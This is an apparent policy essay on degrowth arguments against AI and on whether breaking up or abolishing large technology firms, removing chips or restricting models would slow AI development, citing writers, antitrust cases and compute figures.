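In a milder scenario, governments tax and regulate automated firms so that people get a share of the wealth. Pueyo sees three obstacles to this. First, global competition makes it hard for governments to take powers back from markets, and it will be harder still once every part of life depends on computers. Second, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he argues that banning particular features of AI may be technically impossible. Third, he argues that people living on the profits of firms that no longer needed them would be parasites in the biological sense, but could not survive as natural parasites do, by breeding fast enough to make up for large numbers of deaths.

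The comparison with parasites is weaker than he thinks. Pensioners and children have lived on other people's production for generations in highly competitive economies. Pensioners can do this because they vote and have legal rights, so their position depends on politics rather than biology. Pueyo's first obstacle is the serious one, because governments that had handed their powers to markets could no longer protect anyone.

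His remedy is to change which firms competition rewards. He recommends a scheme by the Austrian writer Christian Felber, in which firms publish a "common good balance sheet" of social and environmental scores. The public helps to design the scores, and independent auditors ideally check them. Customers, banks and public bodies would then favour firms with good scores. A firm that raised wages or used fewer resources would sell more, so in the equation F would rise along with w. The scores could also cover how dangerous a firm's software is. Big firms would become democratic, and international markets would come under democratic control.

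Pueyo thinks this would reduce the pressure to innovate and so slow technological change. Citizens would then decide how far to develop AI, though he admits this would still be hard. He does not call for abolishing computing, and the voters might well choose to have a lot of AI. He sets a deadline because he fears a point of no return that could come well before superintelligence.

### The economic alignment problem

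AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems behave as people intend. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the economy needs aligning first, because an economy that pursues endless growth at the expense of people and nature will produce AI that does the same. They write from post-growth economics, a family of approaches that includes degrowth and rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries.

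O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developing advanced AI in such an economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. That is doubtful, because developers train models to predict text and earn good ratings, not to raise GDP. The economy influences a model less directly, by determining which products companies think will sell and how long they can test them. This weaker claim is enough to support most of the policies O'Neill and colleagues want.

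Their own data concern the effects of AI on work. They compared 417 occupations using two sets of estimates of how easily machines could do each job. In the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs tended to be the least satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, this pattern weakened or even reversed, and teachers and therapists were among those exposed. This is a reason to worry about who gains from automation, but it does not show that growth causes it.

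Several of the policies that O'Neill and colleagues propose would limit AI directly. Governments could cap data centres' energy use, set "compute budgets" and tax environmental damage. Other policies would change who owns AI. Labs could become non-profits under collective ownership, or states could nationalise them or pool the work in an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. A job guarantee, shorter working hours and limits on wealth would protect people whose work disappears. O'Neill and colleagues also prefer specialised tools to agents, AI systems that act on their own. They want developers to aim for "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once instead of maximising one measure.

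None of these policies requires dismantling anything, though an energy cap could have nearly the same effect. If governments lowered the cap every year, operators would eventually have to switch machines off. A fixed cap would be much weaker, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do almost any intellectual task a human can, might help run a post-growth economy. It could work out how to meet everyone's needs with few resources, and citizens would vote on the options it offered. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for simple tools. They imagine a system that understands human needs better than existing institutions do, and such a system would have great influence over the choices it put to voters.

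### What decomputing would withdraw

Dan McQuillan thinks AI's politics are built into the technology, so he does not want to put it under better management. In *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (2025), he treats the industry's drive for scale as a form of the belief in growth, and argues that as systems get bigger, their decisions move further from the people they affect.

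Decomputing begins with opposition to data centres. In *Labour's AI Action Plan*, McQuillan (2025) calls for people to refuse new ones built for AI, arguing that they harm the environment and run software that harms society. He cites West London, where data centres had taken so much of the electricity supply that new housing had to wait. He went further when speaking to Hendrix (2025), in *Is an Anti-Fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, saying "Stop the data centers where they stand right now". He wanted the land turned into commons. It is unclear whether he meant that sites already running should close, which would be dismantling, or only that construction should end, which would be a moratorium.

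He told Hendrix that his criticism covers everything built on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI, including the systems that predict protein shapes for biologists. He also objects to some offices that use no AI. He argues that when British officials decide benefit claims by mechanical rules, they already work like machines, which makes it easy to replace them with AI. Deautomatisation would give such decisions back to people who can consider each case.

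McQuillan suggests that his councils of workers and residents grow out of union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups. They would judge tools by their "conviviality". The social critic Ivan Illich called tools convivial if people can control them and become more independent by using them. The degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter has turned the idea into questions, such as how a technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. McQuillan does not trust regulators or political parties to do any of this. He also does not want European states to build their own AI in the name of digital sovereignty, which he thinks would help the far right.

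When readers of McQuillan's 2022 book Resisting AI asked him for a plan, he told Hendrix that he had only been trying to write "a general pattern". Some of this vagueness is deliberate, since a detailed plan would take decisions away from the councils. But he leaves open some questions that no single council could settle. A data centre serves users in many countries, so its neighbours are only a few of the people affected. If they turn it away, the company can build in the next county. Nurses may want an AI scanner that runs on chips the neighbours want removed. McQuillan offers no rule for such conflicts and no way to enforce a refusal against a company that a government supports. One of his models is a plan that workers at the British arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace drew up in the 1970s to make socially useful products instead of arms. He concedes that it failed because the workers lacked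 political power.

He also makes the choice look easier than it is by insisting that generative AI is useless. That claim has become harder to defend, because the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months by the measure that O'Neill and colleagues use. To give up AI, the councils would have to give up things that some of their own members value.

### How people might give up digital systems

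Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) are researchers in Grenoble who want less digital technology in general. In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, they ask why societies find it so hard to go back, and describe three ratchets that make technology easier to adopt than to give up. People come to depend on their devices for love, friendship and dealing with the state. Networks become more useful as more people join, which makes them harder to leave. And when politicians dismantle something, voters lose something immediately, while any benefit comes later.

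Their reason for going back anyway comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory of how complex societies collapse. In his theory, societies solve problems by adding specialists, rules and infrastructure, all of which take energy to maintain. Each addition helps less than the one before, until a shock brings the society down. A society can sometimes avoid this by simplifying itself first, as Tainter thinks the Byzantine Empire did. Girard and colleagues admit that his cases were far smaller than today's world economy and that innovation can postpone the decline.

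They propose starting with small groups whose members identify the digital systems they are attached to and what they need each one for. The members then decide together which systems to give up and find other ways to meet those needs. For example, a town that wanted to stop using AI to sort applications for social housing would first find out who relied on the system. It would then hire and train clerks and make arrangements for applicants who cannot travel, and only after that switch the software off. The order matters because, as Girard and colleagues note, people adopt a technology before they know all its benefits but give it up knowing exactly what they will lose.

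Nobody has shown that the method works for AI, and Girard and colleagues present it as a subject for further research. Their examples of alternative technology include a solar-powered website and a wireless network that Cubans built to get round government restrictions on the internet. The Cuban network gives little evidence of whether people with fast connections would give them up. Small groups also have little effect on supply, because if a town stops using a chatbot, the data centre can sell the spare capacity to someone else.

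### From ending growth to dismantling

These writers disagree about a good deal, but they share most of one argument:

1. Companies in a growth economy have to keep expanding, and AI has become one of their main ways of doing so.
2. They will therefore build AI that serves expansion, even where it harms people or nature.
3. Rules that leave this pressure in place will not hold.
4. Society should therefore stop organising its economy around growth.
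5. It should also take large-scale AI computing out of use.

| | Would end growth as the goal | Would withdraw large-scale AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pueyo | Yes | Leaves it to a democratic decision |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Yes | No, they would limit it and change its owners |
| Girard and colleagues | Yes | In part, as groups decide to give systems up |
| McQuillan | Yes | Yes, but he does not say how much of what exists |

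The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. If the pursuit of growth makes AI harmful, a society that stopped pursuing growth could presumably keep the machines and use them well. An argument for removing them needs a further premise. McQuillan's is that large systems concentrate power no matter who owns them. Michael Kwet, whose programme against Big Tech also draws on degrowth, shares this view to some extent. Girard and colleagues rely on shortages of energy and metals, which would justify a smaller computing industry but not necessarily the end of AI.

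The first premise is also too broad. The economist Naudé (2024), in *What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School*, calls it a "growth-or-die rule", under which firms must make profits to pay interest and dividends, which requires markets that keep growing. But many family businesses stay the same size for decades. The rule does fit companies that have raised money on the promise of rapid growth, including the big AI developers. Naudé concludes that it is perhaps best to bid AI farewell but does not say how.

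### Armies and planned economies

Governments also want AI for weapons and surveillance, so growth is not the only reason for building it. Naudé fits military AI into the growth argument because he thinks technology companies have nearly exhausted online profits and are turning to armies as their next customers. That may explain why companies want to sell, but governments have their own reasons to buy. A country that gave up growth would still have armed neighbours, and if it nationalised its AI labs, as O'Neill and colleagues suggest, the same state would control both the labs and the army.

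Some government demand for AI does come from the pursuit of growth. Britain's Labour government has promised a twentyfold increase in the country's computing capacity. Critch and Luke write in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?* that AI is central to the government's hopes for growth and its plans for a more modern and efficient state. A government that no longer wanted growth would still want AI to modernise the state and make it more efficient.

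Planned economies are a harder test for Pueyo's model, which depends on competition between firms. The Soviet Union had no market of competing firms, yet in 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run its planned economy. Soviet leaders never fully funded the network, and by the end of the decade they had decided to copy machines from the American company IBM. In the early 1970s Chile's socialist government hired Stafford Beer, a British management theorist whom McQuillan often quotes, to design a computer system for its nationalised industries. Both governments wanted large-scale computing without capitalism, but neither developed it nearly as fast as American companies did.

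Degrowth writers can fairly reply that Soviet planners were obsessed with growth too. But that reply blames growth in general rather than markets, and Pueyo's equation, which depends on competition between firms, doesn't explain the Soviet case. Growth and competition probably explain the speed and size of the AI industry better than its existence. A society without them might still build AI, though it would do so more slowly and perhaps stop at a lower level.

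### Critics who would keep AI under new owners

Many people on the left share the diagnosis but want to take AI over rather than shrink it. Shearer and Davies (2025) accuse the British government of ignoring the market power of a few AI firms, or of being resigned to it. They object to a partnership that uses state power to enrich companies such as Microsoft. Their complaint is about who benefits, and the state could address much of it by bargaining harder, without closing any data centres.

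Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* calls for AI that communities control, with open models and public money for the people who maintain useful tools. Communities would share designs and software worldwide and make machines locally, as small farmers in France and the United States already do with their tools. Girard and colleagues recommend the same arrangement to reduce dependence on global supply chains. It suits farm tools better than AI because, although anyone can download a model, few places could make the chips to run it. Communities would still depend on the companies that can. Open models would also make AI harder to withdraw later.

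*People's Compute* (2025) proposes research on how designers could help put computing infrastructure under democratic control. McQuillan would probably answer that a huge data centre remains a centralised system even if the public owns it. Some evidence supports his suspicion. Galanos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a London talk on whether to participate in AI or abolish it, described how people in power have often taken over participatory methods that began as collective resistance. Still, these methods may be worth improving even though they are open to abuse, and McQuillan's councils could be taken over in the same way.

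Public ownership could make little difference to someone who fears superintelligence. A publicly owned lab might face less pressure to hurry, but it could still build a system nobody could control.

### The evidence for degrowth

The argument assumes that a society can deliberately shrink its economy without great hardship. *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, a 2024 paper by the economists Savin and van den Bergh, examined 561 English-language publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in their titles and classed almost 90% of them as opinion. Only 71 analysed data or built a formal model, and 23 of those relied on qualitative material, mostly interviews. The paper also found that most studies looked at small, local cases with no clear lesson for a whole economy, and that the few on public support mostly judged degrowth politically infeasible.

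Savin and van den Bergh's review infuriated degrowth researchers. Parrique (2024), in *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, objected that many of the best studies do not use the word "degrowth" in their titles. Julia Steinberger, who led a large degrowth project, said that about half of its 33 papers analysed data or built models, but only two would have qualified for the review. The review also left out a very influential 2018 study by O'Neill and others, which measured how well countries meet basic needs and how far they exceed environmental limits. Parrique also argued that theory is part of science, and that calling it opinion would condemn most of political economy.

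Parrique is right about the titles, so the figure of 90% does not describe the whole field. The sample also contains 84 letters, editorials, conference papers and similar items, though leaving them all out would lower the share from 87% to no less than 85%. But many of the studies he wants to add measure environmental damage and human needs. They support the claim that rich countries consume too much, but offer less evidence on whether a country could deliberately cut back and remain stable. A few simulations compare degrowth with other policies. Parrique points out that nobody has yet attempted a coordinated reduction of production and consumption, so there is little to observe.

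Critics also complain that degrowth is a vague idea. According to the Economics Observatory's *Degrowth*, some supporters reply that this is to be expected in a social science that deals with values. That is a reasonable defence of a research field, but a government that had to decide which data centres to close would need something more exact.

Even less research connects degrowth with AI. O'Neill and colleagues found only Pueyo's paper and one study of a particular kind of machine learning. They also cite a forecast that, as of April 2026, put the arrival of the first general AI system in 2032. Six years is very little time to replace an economic system, and Pueyo wanted the change to come before AI made it impossible. Caps on compute and energy could come sooner, because a government can impose them while its economy is still growing.

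## Whether breaking up or abolishing the large firms would stop AI

Closing a company is much quicker than replacing an economic system, and a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute. Critics hope that AI, or at least the harmful kind, would shrink if governments broke up or abolished these companies. The result would depend on what happened to their chips, staff and finished models, which most of these critics hardly discuss.

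### What only a few companies can afford

Five companies expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google's parent company Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the first four companies' spending at nearly three times what it was two years earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion from the same four in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year before. Some of the money goes on things like Amazon's warehouses,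 but AI accounts for most of the growth.

In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute argues that AI did not have to become this expensive. Around 2012 researchers found that they could improve models a great deal just by using more data and compute. The companies that already had the most of both hired the researchers and built their strategy on scale. Smaller developers then had to rent data centres from these companies and rely on them to reach customers. The institute calls the focus on scale a choice, and it suited the companies that made it. But larger models also worked better, so other companies might well have made the same choice.

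Large firms also influence governments. According to the AI Now Institute, they play states and towns off against each other to win tax breaks for data centres, and lobby against laws that would hinder them. This influence is an argument for reducing their power, but it also makes governments less likely to do so.

### Profiting whichever product wins

The AI Now Institute's main claim about the market is that companies that rent out cloud computing, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, gain whichever AI product succeeds. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply and can charge a lot for it. If models become cheaper to run, the same data centres can serve more customers, and demand will probably grow. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones with far less compute. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17% in a day, but Amazon's and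 Meta's rose.

Apparent competitors often depend on the same few companies. In 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, was deeply in debt and relied on Microsoft for much of its business. Large firms also control access to customers, since Google can put its model into its search engine and Microsoft can put one into its office software. A campaign that shut down ChatGPT would therefore do little damage to these firms, which would sell the same computing to the next chatbot.

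The AI Now Institute overstates its case when it says "the house always wins". Four of the five big spenders, all but Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. Partly because of worries about this spending, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October. The institute itself points out that data centres built for AI chips are hard to convert to ordinary computing. Their owners could lose enormous sums if demand for AI collapsed.

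A crash would not necessarily remove the machines, though. After the dot-com crash of 2000, private equity firms bought underused data centres and profited a few years later when cloud computing grew rapidly. Cheap second-hand AI chips could similarly help developers who cannot afford new ones.

### Influence over research

*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that large technology companies also steer AI research. At two leading conferences, the share of papers with at least one author from these companies rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. Google employees helped write 167 of the 1,428 papers at one of these conferences in 2019. In 2004, 21% of new PhDs in AI-related fields from American and Canadian universities went into industry, compared with 70% in 2020. Seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, one of the field's main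 conferences, had corporate affiliations in 2025.

Most of these data end before ChatGPT appeared, and the companies' role has probably grown since. The data show where researchers work, but not what they would have studied elsewhere. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues believe the companies pushed the field towards ever larger, general-purpose systems because size gives them an advantage over universities. That is plausible, though many academics also wanted to build such systems and could not afford to.

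Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think technical fixes and regulation are important but not enough. They want researchers to refuse the companies' money, form unions, blow the whistle, and join start-ups that workers own and run democratically. If enough skilled people refused, they could slow a company down without a court order. But a worker-owned start-up that wanted to train a large model would have to rent chips, most likely from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

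### Kwet's case for abolition

Michael Kwet, an American scholar who draws on degrowth, wants to abolish these firms. In an excerpt that Truthdig published from his book *Digital Degrowth*, he looks at the world's thousand or so largest digital technology companies. American firms make up 55% of them and have 77% of their market value and 59% of their revenue. Chinese firms have 6% of the value and 11% of the revenue. Kwet calls this dominance "digital colonialism", because rich countries own the technology while people in poor ones dig up the metals and label the data.

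Unlike most opponents of data centres, he thinks their direct damage to the environment is fairly small. He calculates that AI will cause just under 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2035, even on high forecasts. He worries instead that technology companies enrich a country with 4% of the world's people and about a third of its wealth. He argues that a planet with limited resources cannot support everyone at the standard of living of an American software engineer, so the wealth has to be spread out.

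This is why the moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez disappoints Kwet. In his 2026 Truthdig essay *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, he objects that even if American workers got a share of AI's economic gains, the companies would still own AI, so workers would have to keep fighting them for better pay. He adds that most of the world's people would get nothing. He argues similarly that a law can forbid a company to spy on its users, but as long as the company still has the means to spy, a later government can lift the ban. He also dismisses antitrust law because he thinks it gives a false impression of change.

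Kwet is right that a company with the money and the machines can keep fighting a rule until it wins. But governments can also reverse public ownership. In 1984 the British government sold most of state-owned British Telecom, and few people expected it to return to public ownership. Kwet also thinks that people who owned technology collectively would be unlikely to put themselves under surveillance, but plenty of neighbourhoods have put up their own cameras.

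Kwet proposes a worldwide "Digital Tech Deal", which would phase out Big Tech and give workers and communities ownership of the digital economy. An earlier version, from 2022, would also phase out intellectual property and turn cloud data centres and networks into shared infrastructure. Kwet still wants AI, so long as it produces "global equality". His plan would remove the owners but leave the machines in place, except where his general limits on resource use required otherwise, so it should not be expected to end AI.

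### Four ways to deal with a firm

"Breaking up" or "abolishing" a large technology firm can mean at least four different things. Google is a good example because it designs its own AI chips, rents computing power to other companies and trains leading models.

**Splitting the firm.** A court could order Google to sell its Chrome browser or YouTube. Google would keep its AI laboratory after either sale, and the buyer might be another AI developer. OpenAI offered to buy Chrome when the US government was trying to make Google sell it. As the AI Now Institute explains, AI start-ups need a way to reach customers, and a browser with billions of users would provide one.

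A more drastic order could divide the laboratory in two, giving each half a copy of the latest model and half the chips. With half the compute, each could still train a model about 71% as large on about 71% as much data. Better methods might make up the difference within a year. The two halves would also compete with each other, which would give each a new reason to hurry.

**Separating the cloud from model development.** Google could keep its data centres and sell its AI laboratory, which would then rent computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the world's leading developers, already rent nearly all of theirs, so the laboratory would not need to own data centres. With no model of its own to favour, Google would have a strong incentive to rent chips to all of the laboratory's rivals.

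A strict separation could slow some developers, however. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, which spends much of its money on their computing. If the law banned such deals, young developers would have to find other investors. This would hurt new start-ups more than companies that are already well known.

**Public ownership.** The government could buy or seize Google, but that alone would not stop AI. The chips and models would keep running, although some researchers might leave if the state paid them less. A cautious government could order its managers to stop training stronger models, without having to win a lawsuit. One that feared a foreign rival could instead put far more money into the AI laboratory than shareholders would have risked.

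**Closure with assets retired.** The government could dissolve Google, delete its models and destroy its chips. This is the only operation that counts as dismantling in the strict sense, and the only one certain to reduce the amount of AI computing at first. But it would be easy to close the company without retiring its assets. In an ordinary bankruptcy, creditors sell whatever has value, so the chips go to new owners.

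Even destroying the large firms' AI computers might not have a lasting effect. Suppose the government scrapped the 71% of the world's AI compute that its five largest owners held at the end of 2025, but left the chip factories alone. If the world's stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, which is slower than its recent growth, the factories could replace the lost compute in about nine months. They would have lost their biggest customers and might have to cut prices, but lower prices would attract new customers.

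| Operation | Chips | Staff | Models | Probable effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the firm | Keep running | Stay, or join a new rival | Keep running, perhaps at two companies | Brief disruption, then more competition |
| Separating cloud from models | Keep running for any paying customer | Stay | Keep running | More competition, though young developers may find less money |
| Public ownership | Keep running | Mostly stay | Keep running unless the state objects | Whatever the government wants |
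| Closure with assets retired | Destroyed | Look for new jobs | Deleted, except for copies elsewhere | A sharp fall, which lasts only if nobody replaces the chips |

Researchers would keep their knowledge after their firm closed, and a government can delete only the copies of a model that it can find. If other companies were still free to build AI, they would hire many of the researchers within weeks.

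### Whether smaller firms could pay

Advocates of break-ups who want to slow AI can answer that smaller firms could not afford the largest training runs. Microsoft made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year, mostly from business software and cloud services. A laboratory on its own would not have that income.

This is partly right, but training one model costs far less than equipping the whole industry. At mid-2025 prices, buying 100,000 chips to train a leading model would have cost about $3 billion, and renting them for one training run would have cost much less. The four biggest spenders will spend about 240 times that purchase price in 2026. Training runs have grown since mid-2025, and developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Still, a company a tenth the size of Google could pay for a very large model if somebody else owned the data centre.

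A break-up could make data centres harder to finance. Four of the five big spenders now invest more cash than they generate, so more of the money has to come from lenders and investors. They trust Google partly because its advertising business could repay them even if AI failed. They would probably charge a separate AI company more, and might refuse to finance the biggest sites. A break-up could therefore slow construction for a few years if investors were nervous. If they were confident, those who had received shares in each part of a divided Google could put their money into the part that built AI.

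### What happened after AT&T's break-up

The break-up of the American telephone company AT&T gives some idea of what to expect. By the early 1980s AT&T ran most of the country's local telephone lines and carried nearly all its long-distance calls. It also made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Under a 1982 settlement, the company handed its local networks to seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984 and kept its long-distance business, its factories and Bell Labs.

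Telephone service continued after the break-up of AT&T, and long-distance calls became much cheaper, partly because regulators changed the fees that carriers paid to local networks. Americans made many more of these calls. AT&T's rivals MCI and Sprint built national fibre-optic networks, and AT&T hurried to modernise its own. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to less than 60% in ten years. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later found that American inventors patented more in telecommunications after the break-up, mainly because of companies that had never belonged to AT&T.

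MCI also shows that a smaller firm can sometimes find the money. It raised about $1 billion in 1983 by selling high-risk bonds, and spent heavily on its network. Bell Labs, however, gradually moved away from fundamental research towards work that would pay off sooner, and never regained its old importance. If the same happened in AI, a break-up might produce more new products and fewer scientific breakthroughs. People who fear superintelligence would welcome fewer breakthroughs but would have to accept faster competition.

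The comparison has limits. AT&T had kept rivals out for decades, so breaking it up released a lot of competition. AI developers already compete fiercely, so splitting one of them would increase competition less. Break-ups also don't always last. By 2006, four of the seven regional companies had recombined into a single company under the AT&T name.

### The cases against Google, Meta and Amazon

The US government has had far less success breaking up today's technology firms. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has lost all three of its attempts, two against Google and one against Meta.

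The latest defeat came in September 2026, when Judge Leonie Brinkema refused the government's request to make Google sell its advertising exchange and the software that websites use to manage their advertising space. She had already ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in the technology that sells this space. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), she thought a sale would be too complicated, noted that the government had not lined up a buyer, and believed that new rules could achieve the same thing. Google must now let competitors connect to its systems on equal terms for six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for.

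Montoya, who wanted a break-up, complains that Judge Brinkema played down evidence that Google invented a new trick each time it gave up an old one. European regulators also disagree with Brinkema, saying that only a sale would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). The US Justice Department may still appeal.

One of Brinkema's reasons against a sale was that AI might disrupt the market for website advertising. Judge Amit Mehta had reasoned similarly when he let Google keep Chrome in the search case. Montoya thinks Mehta was wrong and that AI has strengthened Google in search. Since both judges treated progress in AI as a reason to leave a monopolist intact, courts are unlikely to break one up to slow AI down.

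The other cases are moving slowly:

- The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in 2020. Both sides have appealed, and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.
- The Federal Trade Commission wanted Meta to give up Instagram and WhatsApp, but a judge ruled in 2025 that Meta had no monopoly. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) covers the commission's attempt to have the case reinstated.
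- The commission sued Amazon in 2023. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes an argument over whether the trial can begin in late March 2027 as planned.

Even complete victory in the Google and Meta cases would have had little effect on AI. The government asked the courts to make Google sell its Chrome browser and some advertising software, and to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Google would have kept its AI laboratory, chips and cloud business, and Meta would have kept most of its data centres. Competition law deals with companies that exclude their rivals, and a competitive market can still produce a dangerous product, so a government that wanted to close AI companies would need a new law.

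### Who would take the lead

If one large firm disappeared, its American competitors would take its place. OpenAI and Anthropic would be obvious candidates, unless the government had scrapped the chips they rent. If it closed the five largest chip owners and scrapped their chips, the two companies would have very little computing power until they found new suppliers. They could still hire researchers and buy whatever the chip factories made next.

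A law that stopped every American company from developing AI would give Chinese developers the lead. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models in the world, and these are only some months behind the strongest American models. If the chips held by the five largest American owners disappeared, China's share of the world's AI compute would rise from just over 5% to more than a sixth. Kwet says that China "isn't even close" to the United States, but his figures measure the wealth of companies rather than the ability of their models.

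Chinese companies might, however, take the lead and still advance more slowly than the Americans do now, because they would have no American models to learn from and too few advanced chips. The AI Now Institute mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of one of OpenAI's. Someone who feared superintelligence might consider slower progress under Chinese leadership an improvement, at least for a few years, though an American politician who cared about beating China would call it a disaster. Kwet, who calls the American ruling class and its technology empire "public enemy #1", would be unlikely to regret the loss of American leadership.

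Governments might also continue developing AI themselves. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all contributed to Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to help with decisions in military operations. An army that relied on such systems would want to keep them after their makers closed. It could hire the same engineers and take over some of the data centres, and the public would then know even less about what the engineers were building.

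## What can be copied and what would have to be learned again

An army that took over a closed AI company would want its engineers, finished models and chips. It could copy the models in an afternoon, but it would need a factory to make more chips. Krueger's case for removing hardware depends on chips being much harder to reproduce than the rest of AI. He fears that as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, governments will drift into spying on everyone who might be building it. He argues that they could avoid this mass surveillance by removing the chips early.

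### Models, methods, chips and skills

A trained model is a file that anyone can copy without understanding it, and the copy works as well as the original. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is harder, because just holding it in memory takes 18 H100 chips, which cost more than half a million dollars at mid-2025 prices. Ordinary processors can run very large models, but slowly. In early 2025 hobbyists ran a DeepSeek model about a quarter the size of Kimi K3 on server processors, without AI chips, and got a few words a second.

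Published methods are even harder to take back. Google researchers described the basic design of today's language models in 2017, and universities now teach it to undergraduates. Banning new papers would not erase that knowledge. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a post by a critic of AI regulation in the newsletter From the New World, argues that controlling methods would mean arresting people for publishing research or code. The leading companies publish less than they used to, so some of their best methods exist only in private code and their employees' memories, and could still be lost.

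AI chips are physical objects, and making them requires a fabrication plant. According to the same post, supporters of regulation are right that hardware is by far the easiest part of AI to restrict.

The skills needed to build and run a fab are divided among thousands of engineers at chipmakers and their suppliers. People learn many of these skills by working beside someone who already has them, so the skills spread slowly and can die out if people stop practising them.

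| | How someone gets another one | What dismantling does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Copies a file | Leaves the copies but takes away the best hardware for running them |
| Published method | Reads a paper | Nothing |
| AI chip | Buys one from a fab's customers | Removes every chip that inspectors find |
| Ability to build fabs | Trains teams for years | Scatters the teams, whose skills fade if nobody uses them |

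There are other ways to control AI besides removing hardware. Before a model's release, copies exist only on servers that its developer owns or rents, and a government could forbid the developer to publish it. The developer would also have to prevent theft, which is difficult because one employee could copy the model onto a hard drive. Once a model is public, governments can do little except restrict the hardware or watch the people who use the model.

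### How soon an ability becomes public

Developers of closed models let customers use them but keep the parameters private. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and about May 2026. On its index of overall ability, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months.

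*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a wider gap. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

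Even ten months is short compared with the time governments need to negotiate a treaty. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, and governments take two years to agree to remove AI chips and then remove them. By then, open-weight models would probably have had the same ability for more than a year. A ban on publishing stronger models could delay this, but China would have to join, since the best open-weight models come from there.

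Interconnects AI, a newsletter, describes open models as being in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. Stopping the closed developers would therefore probably slow the open ones too, but it would not take back anything already public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a recent example of what public models can do. In a report from October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 created working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

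Someone attacking a few targets needs to run only one copy of such a model. Removing AI chips would therefore end most ordinary use of chatbots long before it stopped a determined criminal. Removing the chips would do more to prevent superintelligence, at least as long as building it required an enormous training run.

### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about copying decades before anyone could download a capable AI model. Part of his alarm came from a passage by Kaczynski about people becoming so dependent on machines that they could not turn them off. Joy read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. He still thought the passage had some merit, although one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of his.

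Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices out of individual atoms and molecules) posed a new kind of threat. Unlike a bomb, an engineered microbe or a robot that copies itself can multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret information. Joy expected the new technologies to need no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous harm. He added that ideas can be copied freely and can't be taken back once they are out.

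Joy considered building defences, but thought that a shield strong enough to work would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to stop. Moving into space would leave most people behind. The only realistic option he saw was relinquishment, which means giving up a technology that a society has or could have. For him this meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check laboratories and online activity on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that many people would resist the loss of privacy.

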